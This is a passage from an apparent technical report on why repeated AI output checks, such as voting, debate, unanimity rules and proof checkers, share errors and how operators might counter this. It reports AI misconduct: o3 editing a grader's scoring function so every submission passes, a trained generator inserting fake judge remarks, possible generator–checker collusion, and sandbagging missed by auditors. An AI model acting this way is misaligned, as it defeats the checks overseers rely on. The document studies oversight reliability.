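Voting on an open-ended decision is harder, because sound voters may propose different decisions. Paul Christiano proposed reliability amplification in 2016 to address this. He wanted to build a more capable AI system by combining many copies of a weaker one, but combining copies also creates more chances for failure. If a result depends on ten decisions, each with a 1% chance of being harmful, and a single harmful decision ruins it, the result is bad about 10% of the time.

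In Christiano's model of failure, each copy, or agent, is well-intentioned with probability 1 − ε and adversarial with probability ε. To make one decision, the system draws three agents, lets them talk, and has each propose an action. The agents then vote, each approving as many of the three proposals as it likes. The system picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

With ε = 1%, two or more of the three agents are adversarial in about 0.03% of decisions, which all count as failures. Exactly one is adversarial in about 2.9% of decisions. If the two sound agents always vote down its proposal, the overall failure rate is 3ε² − 2ε³, or 0.03%, the same as for a three-way majority vote. If they can't tell good proposals from bad ones, their choice is no better than random, and the failure rate stays at 1%.

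Christiano thought the error would fall to the order of ε² at best. He thought it more likely that sound agents would recognise bad proposals only some of the time, which would cut the error by a constant factor. For example, if a lone adversarial agent still got its way 10% of the time, the failure rate would fall from 1% to about 0.3%. Repeating the procedure might reduce it further.

Repeated checks help only if the sound agents can agree on a good answer. Christiano describes a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each agent picks an answer at random. If the agents with good answers can't recognise one another's answers as good, no vote can bring the failure rate below 1%. Long tasks make agreement harder. If the group adopts one agent's first move without understanding the plan behind it, the others can't take over when that agent later fails.

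A release check mostly avoids this difficulty, because the judge gives a yes or no on one finished output. The difficulty returns when the judge must decide whether an output is informative enough. In the lease example, one judge might accept "a fee may apply" and another might insist on the amount. If the operator hasn't decided which judge is right, neither verdict is an error, and a vote shows only which standard is more common.

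The agents' abilities also have to be roughly balanced. Christiano gives the extreme case of a malicious superintelligence that appears with probability ε in a group otherwise made up of friendly humans. Two humans who deliberate with it would probably do what it wants, even though they outnumber it. Even a less capable adversary could tip the choice between two sound proposals towards the one with a hidden flaw. When debate-based checks are repeated, the generator argues in every debate, so adding more checks doesn't outvote a generator that can outargue the judge.

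Christiano's scheme also assumes that failure depends on which agent the system happens to draw. If nearly every agent gets a question wrong, voting makes an error on it more likely. Christiano treated such questions as a separate problem.

### Small tests inside one check

Zhang and colleagues repeat tests within a single check. A person tests one small part of the generator's claim at a time, such as one requirement of the conference schedule, and accepts the claim only after enough tests pass. They prove one theorem about false claims and one about true claims, and neither requires the tests to be independent.

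Three numbers describe each test:

- q is an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes the test when the person carries it out correctly.
- c is a lower limit on the chance that the person carries it out correctly.
- r, which the paper writes as a, is a lower limit on the chance that an honest generator defending a true claim gives an adequate answer, one that is truthful, checkable and sufficient to pass.

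The limits can differ between tests, but each has to hold whatever happened earlier in the check, including mistakes that nobody noticed.

A false claim fails a test with probability at least c(1 − q), so it passes with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

This formula is based on the cautious assumption that a false claim passes every test the person gets wrong. With q = 0.20 and c = 0.985, q̄ is 0.212.

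The person keeps an evidence score, which starts at 1. Each passed test divides the score by that test's q̄, so a test that false claims rarely pass adds more evidence. A failed test sets the score to zero, and the person rejects the claim. The person accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest probability of false acceptance that the operator will tolerate. If δ is 5%, the score must reach 20. The person also rejects the claim if the number of tests reaches a set limit first. Questions that only ask for clarification leave the score unchanged but count towards the limit.

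The first theorem is that a false claim is accepted with probability at most δ, even if the generator adapts its answers to everything said so far. Suppose the claim is false and the score is M. After the next test, the score is M/q̄ with probability at most q̄ and zero otherwise, so it is at most M on average. The average score therefore never rises above 1. This means at most 5% of false claims can reach a score of 20, because if more did, their scores alone would bring the average above 1.

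The theorem doesn't require independence, because the chance of passing a series of tests is always the chance of passing the first, times the chance of passing the second after passing the first, and so on. Independence would fix each of these factors exactly, but the theorem requires only an upper limit on each. For the schedule, drawing a new requirement at random for every test provides that limit, because earlier answers can't influence the draw and a schedule with a clash always violates at least one requirement.

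The same reasoning would apply to repeating a whole check. If a bad output never had more than a 30% chance of passing the next check, whatever the earlier verdicts, requiring three acceptances would limit false acceptance to 2.7%. But a measured a_b of 0.20 is only an average, and bad outputs that have already passed two checks may be unusually deceptive.

The second theorem covers true claims. If K passed tests are enough to reach the required score within the limit, the person accepts a true claim from an honest generator with probability at least

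r₁c₁ × r₂c₂ × … × r_K c_K.

This result has the same form as a_gⁿ, and again the tests need not be independent. Unlike the first theorem, it depends on the generator's honesty and competence. A generator that is right but answers questions badly can have its claim rejected.

### The shortest and longest workable review

More tests make false acceptance less likely but give a true claim more chances to fail. An operator who sets a target for each kind of error therefore gets a shortest and a longest workable number of tests. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with targets of at most 10% false acceptance and 20% false rejection. They set q to 0.20 and r to 1, and c starts at 0.985 and falls by 0.001 with each further test. The formulas then give these guarantees:

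| Tests | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2% | 98.5% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 0.04% | 91.8% |
| 11 | 1 in 21 million | 80.1% |
| 12 | 1 in 95 million | 78.0% |

Any number of tests from 2 to 11 meets both targets. Someone who follows the evidence score stops after two, because two passes bring it to 22 and only 10 is needed. Continuing to 11 would add protection the operator hadn't asked for and could lose another 17% of true claims.

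The same calculation works for whole checks if they are independent. Suppose each check passes a good output with probability a_g = 0.95 and a bad one with probability a_b = 0.20, and an output is released only if it passes every check. An operator who wants to release at most 1% of bad outputs and at least 80% of good ones can then use three or four checks. If the limit on bad outputs is 0.1% instead, no number of checks meets both targets, because that limit requires at least five checks and releasing 80% of good outputs allows at most four. The operator then needs a better check or a different rule.

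A person also has limited attention, so more tests mean less effort on each. In Zhang and colleagues' model of effort, when the total effort available rises ninefold, the longest workable review grows from four tests to ten, while the shortest stays at two. The model is only an illustration and uses assumed values for how effort and difficulty affect a person's reliability.

### A matrix product and a long schedule

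Random tests are most useful when a single error affects many of the possible tests. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the generator claims that C is the product of two 20-by-20 matrices, A and B. The person draws a random column t of zeros and ones and compares A(Bt) with Ct, using a calculator for the arithmetic. If C is right, the two results always agree. If C has a wrong entry, one position in t determines whether that entry counts towards the result. At most one of the two possible values in that position can hide the error, whatever the rest of t contains. The test therefore exposes a wrong C at least half the time, so q is 0.5. Rūsiņš Freivalds published this test in 1977.

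The targets are 5% false acceptance and 10% false rejection. Zhang and colleagues compare five of these tests with multiplying the two matrices in full:

| Method | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Five random tests | 3.3% | 91.1% |
| Full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |

Only the random tests meet both targets, and only with exactly five tests. Full multiplication would catch every error if the person did it perfectly, but the example assumes a 6.2% chance of a mistake, which could let a false claim through. With five tests, a false claim is accepted only if it passes all five.

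This advantage depends on how hard the full multiplication is. If the assumed mental load were halved, the chance of a slip would drop to 3.4%, and full multiplication would meet both targets too. Nobody has measured these values in people, and the paper's simulations don't provide them because a model plays the reviewer.

The other example is a schedule of ten sessions with 100 requirements. A single clash may violate only one requirement, so a random draw may have only a 1% chance of finding it. If the person carries out each test correctly 90% of the time, a passed test multiplies the evidence score by only 1.009, and the score takes 332 passed tests to reach 20. If the person draws at random only a fifth of the time and otherwise asks follow-up questions, it takes 1,663, because those questions have no guaranteed chance of finding a clash.

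With a limit of 20 tests, the person would reject every schedule, good or bad. Removing the limit wouldn't help much. Each test has a 10% chance of going wrong, so the guaranteed chance that a correct schedule survives 332 tests is less than one in a quadrillion. To be sure of keeping 80% of correct schedules, the person could make no more than about one mistake in 1,300 tests, even if the generator answered perfectly. Going through the list of 100 requirements once would be much better, and would settle the question if every answer and comparison were right.

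The guarantee also covers only one check of one fixed claim. If the generator revises and resubmits a rejected schedule, the new version gets a new check and its own chance of false acceptance. With δ at 5%, ten false versions in a row have up to a 40% chance of getting one accepted. An operator who allows ten attempts and wants to keep the overall chance below 5% can set δ to 0.5% for each, which raises the required score from 20 to 200.

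## Why repeated checks make the same mistakes

Some of a check's errors are random. The checker may miss a clause it would usually find, or the judge may misread an objection it would usually uphold, and repeating the check can correct these errors. Other errors have a cause that persists across runs. If the tenant in the lease example had uploaded an out-of-date lease, the generator would quote the old fee accurately, the checker would find the quotation in the document, and repeated checks would release the same wrong answer.

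The formulas for independent checks assume that every bad output has the same chance of passing. Suppose instead that each bad output has its own chance p of passing one check. It then passes n checks with probability pⁿ, and the share of bad outputs that gets through is the average of pⁿ over all of them. When p varies, that average is larger than the nth power of the average p. For example, if half of the bad outputs always pass and half never do, twenty checks let through 50% of them, the same share as one check.

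### Five bad outputs that always pass

Take the earlier generator, with b = 0.10, and a check with a_g = 0.95 and a_b = 0.20. Suppose that 5% of the bad outputs always pass and the rest pass 15.8% of the time. The average is still 0.20, so measuring a single check would reveal nothing unusual. If the system releases only what every check accepts, 1,000 outputs give these results:

| Checks | Good outputs released | Bad outputs released | Bad share of releases | Bad share with independent errors |
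|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 855 | 20.0 | 2.29% | 2.29% |
| 2 | 812 | 7.4 | 0.90% | 0.49% |
| 3 | 772 | 5.4 | 0.69% | 0.10% |
| 4 | 733 | 5.1 | 0.69% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 696 | 5.0 | 0.71% | 0.005% |
| 10 | 539 | 5.0 | 0.92% | 0.000002% |

The share of bad outputs is lowest after four checks, at about 0.69%, and rises to 0.92% after ten. By then the checks have removed nearly every bad output they can, and each further check only discards good ones. After 59 checks, about 44 good outputs would remain alongside the five bad ones, a higher share of bad outputs than in the generator's unreviewed work.

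Each further acceptance is also weaker evidence that the output is good. A bad output has a 20% chance of passing the first check. If it passes, it has a 37% chance of passing the second, then 73% for the third and 94% for the fourth, provided it passed all the earlier ones. The chance rises because, after each check, a larger share of the remaining bad outputs are ones that always pass.

The rise in the bad share after four checks depends on good outputs failing at random, and they may not. A judge biased against a certain kind of answer will reject the same good outputs each time. If 4% of good outputs always failed and the rest passed about 99% of the time, a_g would still be 0.95, but ten checks would release about 780 good outputs instead of 539, along with the same five bad ones. The bad share would then rise only from 0.61% at four checks to 0.64% at ten.

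The rates in the example are realistic for current models. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, had five AI models look for misconduct in logs of AI agents. Human reviewers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had already labelled the logs. When set to flag 5% of harmless logs by mistake, the best auditors caught nearly all reward hacking, which is cheating on a task's scoring, and about 80% of sandbagging, which is hiding an ability. For sandbagging, these rates give a_g = 0.95 and a_b = 0.20.

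A detection rate of 80% doesn't show whether a second audit would miss the same 20% of cases, and there is some reason to fear it would miss many of them again. Hall and Thompson quote a warning from METR's investigation of a hack carried out by AI agents that the reviewing model, GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. A reviewer with that tendency would have it in every run. Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are very useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but don't yet seem a feasible way to catch nearly every case.

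### How often language models share mistakes

A checker won't object to a mistake it would have made itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both missed.

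Pairs of models from the same company agreed on more wrong answers than other pairs did. So did pairs of more accurate models, even when their makers and architectures differed. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this. Where the key is wrong, the best models will tend to agree on the right answer, which the leaderboard scores as a shared error. Faulty keys probably don't explain most of a gap this large.

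A model acting as judge tends to miss mistakes that it shares with the model it is checking. Kim and colleagues found that such a judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine models judged free-text answers to 8,707 questions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

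Choosing a judge from another company doesn't fully remove this bias. Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. The false acceptance rate a_b therefore depends on both the generator and the check, so an operator who changes the generator has to measure it again. Among 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes. Those models are now old, and better models make fewer mistakes overall, so it is hard to say whether today's models share more mistakes or fewer.

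Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what the overlap costs a panel. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is φ, then k judges carry about as much information as

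k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. With k = 9 and φ = 0.39, that is 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation can never raise the number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item, and even a unanimous verdict was wrong 9.1% of the time.

An operator repeating a check might reword the prompt or add randomness to the models' output between runs. When Kohli did this, the panel still had between 2.15 and 2.18 effective votes. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the number to 1.94. Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models still had only 2.7 effective votes. Kohli estimates that panels of people would have roughly twice as many effective votes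 as the models.

The cost to a pair of checks is easy to calculate. Suppose they accept bad outputs at rates p₁ and p₂, and that ρ is the correlation between their errors on bad outputs. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that both accept a bad output as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

In the example with five stubborn outputs, both rates are 0.20 and ρ is 0.21, which gives 0.04 + 0.21 × 0.16, or 7.4%, as in the table. The correlation between real models can be higher. When Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge true and false claims, the average correlation between two models' errors on the false claims was 0.25. It rose to 0.28 when they used probes, which are simple classifiers that read the verdict from a model's internal activations. The probes reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted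 from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because they were more accurate.

The correlation between pairs of checks is not enough to determine how many bad outputs would pass three or more checks. Suppose the bad outputs' chances of passing followed a beta distribution with parameters 0.75 and 3, which spreads them smoothly between 0 and 1. The average chance would still be 0.20 and the correlation 0.21, as in the example, and two checks would again let through 7.4% of bad outputs. But ten checks would let through 0.2%, compared with 5% in the example. An operator who had run the check only twice on each test case could not tell these two situations apart.

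Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often every model in a group of three or more fails at once. Chen also tested 67 models on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), so no vote among their answers could have been right on those problems. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations had predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.3%.

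The margin of error is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%, because the estimate rests on 17 cases. Some of those cases may also be correct answers that the grading software misread, a problem that had already forced Chen to regrade every answer once. A debate-based check may also exceed this ceiling, because a checker can sometimes find the flaw in a solution even when it couldn't solve the problem itself.

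### Programs written apart that failed together

Software engineers faced the same problem decades earlier. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and the system compares the results. Swedish State Railways used two such programs and turned the signals red whenever the programs disagreed. The case for the method relied on the assumption that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes.

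In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Every program first had to pass 200 random tests. On a million further tests, all 27 were right more than 99% of the time, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

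Four programmers made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others forgot one of the two possible arrangements when testing whether three points lie on a straight line. This mistake made one program fail 231 tests and another fail 37, all of which the first program also failed. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places.

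Littlewood and Rushby (2010) give a mathematical version of this explanation in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. An input's difficulty for a program is the chance that a program developed in that way will fail on it. The chance that two programs both fail on a random input is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance of the two difficulties. The covariance is positive when the same inputs are hard for both. If one program then fails, the input is probably hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too. The same arithmetic applies when bad outputs differ in their chances of passing a check.

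Additional programs can still help, even when they share mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. The agents produced 69 programs in three languages, and 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of the 48 failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. But the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three, and 68% of all possible groups of three never failed.

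Voting reduced failures by two thirds. Going by the expected count, an average group of three would have failed about 0.3 times in a million tests if the failures had been independent. The formula for independent errors would therefore have overstated the reliability of voting several hundredfold.

Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared mistakes in their experiment came from an unclear specification, while Ron and colleagues traced many of theirs to hard or ambiguous passages in the same specification. A release check can go wrong whether or not its instructions are clear. If the instructions don't define how much detail counts as informative, every repeat may interpret the term in the same way, which may not be what the operator intended.

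### Training against a fixed check

In the worked example, outputs that always pass are only 0.5% of what the generator writes, but training can raise that share. Suppose each round of training makes the generator reproduce the mix of outputs that a single check accepted in the round before. The table then also describes training, with rounds in place of checks. The bad share falls to 0.69% after four rounds and then rises. It is back above 10% after 59 rounds and close to half after 100, while the check accepts a larger share of the outputs in every round.

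The later decline is this steep only because good outputs keep failing at random. But a real generator can produce new errors that pass the check, which this calculation leaves out.

Kenton and colleagues saw much the same sequence in the Google DeepMind experiment with mathematics problems, in the generator trained against a lone judge. Each reward was the average of eight votes, so the set-up already repeated the check. Averaging left the judge's fixed weaknesses in place and arguably gave the generator a clearer signal of where they were.

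The generator exploited some crude weaknesses. It began adding comments to its solutions containing fake remarks by the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions had them when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. It also declared problems flawed and used authoritative language. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Asking the judge to compare two solutions instead of assessing one made the problem worse, because the judge chose solutions for reasons other than correctness.

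Training with a critic kept the judge reliable for longer and prevented the impersonation, though the generator still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Training the critic as well seems to have mattered, because in preliminary trials with critics that never changed, debate did no better than the judge alone.

In a summary of the work, Kenton and colleagues hypothesise that a model optimised strongly against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit that source's flaws unless something in the training prevents it. The evidence so far is narrow because it comes from competition mathematics and from a judge and generator in the same model family.

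A release check normally stays fixed, so an operator who also uses it to train the generator faces the same problem as the lone judge. Using different checks for training and release should help, but only to the extent that their weaknesses differ. Selection without training causes a milder version of the same problem. Someone who tries twenty prompts or five generators and keeps whichever gets the most outputs accepted will favour any that happen to produce errors the check can't detect.

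Kenton and colleagues also warn that debate gives an accurate signal only if both models are trying to win. A generator and a checker that were already misaligned could collude to fool the judge at release, and running the debate again wouldn't stop them. They think the best way to use debate as a safeguard at release is to train the models in it first and then run the full debate on some outputs.

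### Making checks fail separately

Using models from different companies has had only a small measured benefit. In the study by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. In the panel that Kohli tested, each of the three most closely correlated pairs combined models from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

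The formula for two checks shows why lowering their correlation helps so little. If both checks have a false acceptance rate of 0.20, reducing ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share of bad outputs that pass both from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and halving the second check's false acceptance rate lowers it to 6.3%. An operator choosing a second checker should therefore give more weight to its accuracy than to the advantage of using a different maker.

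Different evidence can remove errors that a different model would repeat. A second model reading the same out-of-date lease would be just as wrong about the fee, while a weaker model with the landlord's current copy would find the mistake. Changing the evidence works best when the operator knows why the first check fails. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers work out which causes could disable all their backups together and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make the backups differ. This doesn't always succeed. One aircraft crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

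The equivalent for a release check is to collect known bad outputs that passed several repeated checks and look for what they have in common. If most of them cite a source the checker can't open, giving the checker access to that source will probably help more than running five more debates.

A tool can also fail for different reasons than a model does. A short program that compares the times of every pair of sessions will find a clash in a conference schedule, even if the generator argues persuasively that there isn't one. But the generator must not be able to change the tool. In one of the logs that Hall and Thompson describe, OpenAI's o3 model had to write a program for a coding contest. It found that it shared a software library with the grader and edited the scoring function so that every submission would pass. Running that grader again would have produced the same perfect score.

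Tools of this kind allow a guarantee that two ordinary checks can't offer. Littlewood and Rushby developed this kind of guarantee after work on the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it had no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and an assessor might accept that it probably has no design faults.

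Let p_A be the chance that the first system fails when needed, and p_B the chance that the second contains any design fault. Both systems can fail together only if the first fails and the second has a fault. Whether the second has a fault was settled before the emergency, so the first system's failure on that occasion does not change the chance that the second has one. The chance that both fail is therefore at most p_A × p_B, which is the worst case, where a faulty second system fails every time the first does. If p_A is one in 1,000 and p_B is one in 100, the chance that both fail is at most one in 100,000.

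A release rule under which either check can reject an output has the same structure. If a debate lets through 20% of schedules with clashes, and the comparison program has a 1% chance of having a bug, the chance that a schedule with a clash passes both checks is at most 0.2%. This figure expresses confidence rather than a steady rate, because either the program is sound and no clash gets through, or it is faulty and up to 20% of them do. Littlewood and Rushby add that both probabilities are uncertain, and that an assessor's doubts about one may be tied to doubts about the other, which complicates the multiplication.

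Formal proof checkers are the strongest candidates for the second check. A proof checker is a program that verifies each step of a proof written in a formal language, and its core can be small enough for experts to examine closely. The weak point is usually the translation of the person's question into a formal theorem. If the theorem differs from what the person asked, the checker will correctly accept a proof of the wrong statement. The risk of a bad translation varies between theorems and may be greatest where the debate is also most likely to fail, so the bound doesn't cover it. Most outputs, including advice about a lease, have no formal version to check.

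Proofs written in ordinary prose still depend on readers to check them. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* describes OpenAI's attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. As part of the process, ChatGPT helped to verify an internal model's work. After feedback from experts, OpenAI considered at least five proofs likely to be correct, but one that it had been confident about turned out to be wrong. Digital Watch doesn't report whether ChatGPT had checked that proof.

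Where no such tool exists, an operator can still look for signs of shared error without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give two models both a claim and its opposite, such as that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, and two models that both do this share an error. Suppose both models accept the false claim in ten of 100 pairs, and in six of those ten they both also accept the true one. The operator can detect those six shared errors from the contradictions, but the other four look like ordinary agreement.

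After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this method exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' written verdicts. It misses errors where both models are consistently wrong, which make up a larger share of the shared errors for models trained to be consistent. Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector on the models' activations to find shared errors among the claims that both models accept. Guessing would rank a shared error above a correct agreement 50% of the time. The detector did so 82% of the time on familiar kinds of claim, but only 64% to 66% of the time on new ones.

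## Requiring every check to agree

The unanimity rule releases an output only if every check accepts it. It is common in systems that write mathematical proofs, where one wrong step can invalidate a proof and another attempt requires only more computation.

### Sixty-four acceptances, or five

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained both to write proofs and to check them. When checking a proof, the model lists the faults it finds and gives a score: 1 if the proof is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omitted details, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. There is no debate, so each check is a vote.

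For hard problems, the model writes 64 proofs and checks each of them 64 times. It then takes the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight of its reviews, preferably ones that found faults. It writes a new proof from each pair. The search stops when a proof passes all 64 of its checks, or after 16 iterations.

Human experts graded the best proofs. The model solved five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit for a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for American and Canadian undergraduates, it solved 11 of 12 problems and scored 118 out of 120. The best human score was 90. The proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the model typically identified the real faults in its own proofs.

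Only four of those 24 problems were not fully solved, which is too few to estimate how often a wrong proof would pass. The results also don't establish that correct proofs usually pass, because the search kept going until one did. If the checks err independently, a correct proof needs a 99.8% chance of passing each one to have a 90% chance of passing all 64. At 99% per check, that 90% falls to 53%, and at 95% it falls to under 4%.

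The search can tolerate such losses because each iteration produces up to 512 new proofs and only one has to pass every check. An operator reviewing a single output has no other candidates to fall back on. But generating many candidates also raises the chance that a wrong proof passes. A wrong proof that passes each check 95% of the time has nearly a 4% chance of passing all 64, and among 100 such proofs, there is a 98% chance that at least one passes all 64.

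*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) sets a much lower bar, accepting a solution if it passes all five runs of the checker. A correct solution then needs only a 97.9% chance of passing each check to have a 90% chance of acceptance. The checker separates critical errors from gaps in justification, and the generator revises its solution in response.

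The pipeline solved five of the six olympiad problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5 as the underlying model. When each model instead picked the best of its own 32 attempts, the scores were between 21% and 38%. Huang and Yang did not measure their checker's error rates. They had the impression that it seldom missed a critical error but sometimes objected to gaps no mathematician would mind.

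### What the rule gains and loses on proofs

*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests this more directly. Their method rejects a proof as soon as any check finds an error. In a preliminary trial, adding more checks under this rule steadily improved the results, while adding more votes to a majority changed almost nothing. Most checks miss subtle errors, so a majority vote misses them too.

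Their best method checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and passes the proof only if all of these checks, up to seven, pass it. On 1,000 graded olympiad solutions, a single check by GPT-5-mini passed 92% of the correct proofs and about 34% of the incorrect ones. The longer procedure passed 85% of the correct proofs and 18% of the incorrect ones. Seven independent checks with the single check's error rates would have passed only 55% of the correct proofs and about one incorrect proof in 2,000. The comparison is rough, because most of the seven checks concentrate on part of the proof. Even so, requiring every check to agree rejected fewer correct proofs than the formula for independent checks would suggest, and let through far more incorrect ones.

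Some of the lost proofs deserved to be rejected. Huang and colleagues reviewed by hand a sample of rejected proofs that the benchmark had labelled correct:

| Checker | Critical error missed by the graders | Minor fault | Baseless objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

More than half of the apparent false rejections by the three stronger checkers came from mistakes in the benchmark, whereas nearly all of the small Qwen model's objections were baseless. An operator should therefore read a sample of the objections before concluding that the rule is too strict.

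Research papers are harder to check. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) collected 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that the papers' authors later disclosed. Their checkers missed about 40% of those errors, even when every objection from eight runs was counted. The checkers also raised several objections per paper that matched no disclosed error, though some of these may have pointed to real errors. If sound papers draw a similar number of objections, a rule that rejects a paper on a single objection would reject nearly all of them.

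Barkallah and colleagues also tested 16 proofs from First Proof's second set of research problems. On these proofs, using a better check helped more than repeating an ordinary one. An ordinary AI judge found 54% of the errors that human referees had reported, and further runs barely raised that figure. A model that first rewrote each proof as self-contained pieces and then checked each piece separately found 66% in one run and 71% with repeats.

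### Answers that survive every challenge

A single check can also require unanimity. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), one model answered a multiple-choice question and supported its answer with three to five claims. A second model, acting as both checker and judge, could accept the answer, reject it, or challenge the weakest claim and wait for a reply. Twelve turns without a decision meant rejection. An answer counted as reliable only if the second model accepted it and the first had never changed it.

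Zhang and colleagues later counted how many false and true initial answers met that standard. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, and the other runs used 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge:

| Test | Generator / checker | False answers accepted | True answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
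| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

The two researchers' groups overlap, and the rates are approximate. For Sonnet and Haiku on GPQA Diamond, Sedoc and colleagues earlier reported that 77% of answers were accepted and that 84% of those were right. In the later counts, 55% were accepted and 94% of those were right. A sixth pairing, Opus 4.6 with Sonnet 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam, is missing because its records don't include changes of answer.

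These rates are for a single check. If an operator required three acceptances from Haiku on GPQA Diamond, and the checks erred independently, only about 0.3% of the released answers would be wrong, but the operator would also withhold 70% of the correct ones. With GPT-5.4-mini, that figure would be 84%.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted false answers slightly more often than true ones, though the difference could be chance. If the difference is real, requiring more checks to agree makes the accepted answers less likely to be right. About 19% of Sonnet's initial answers were right, compared with 15% of those that Haiku accepted. Requiring three independent acceptances would lower the share to about 10%. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged the claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate at all.

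Zhang and colleagues also tested deliberate deception on GPQA Diamond. They gave Sonnet the right answer and told it to defend a wrong one, without warning Haiku. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers (6%). When they also told Sonnet that the checker was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 of 198 (9%), a difference that could be due to chance.

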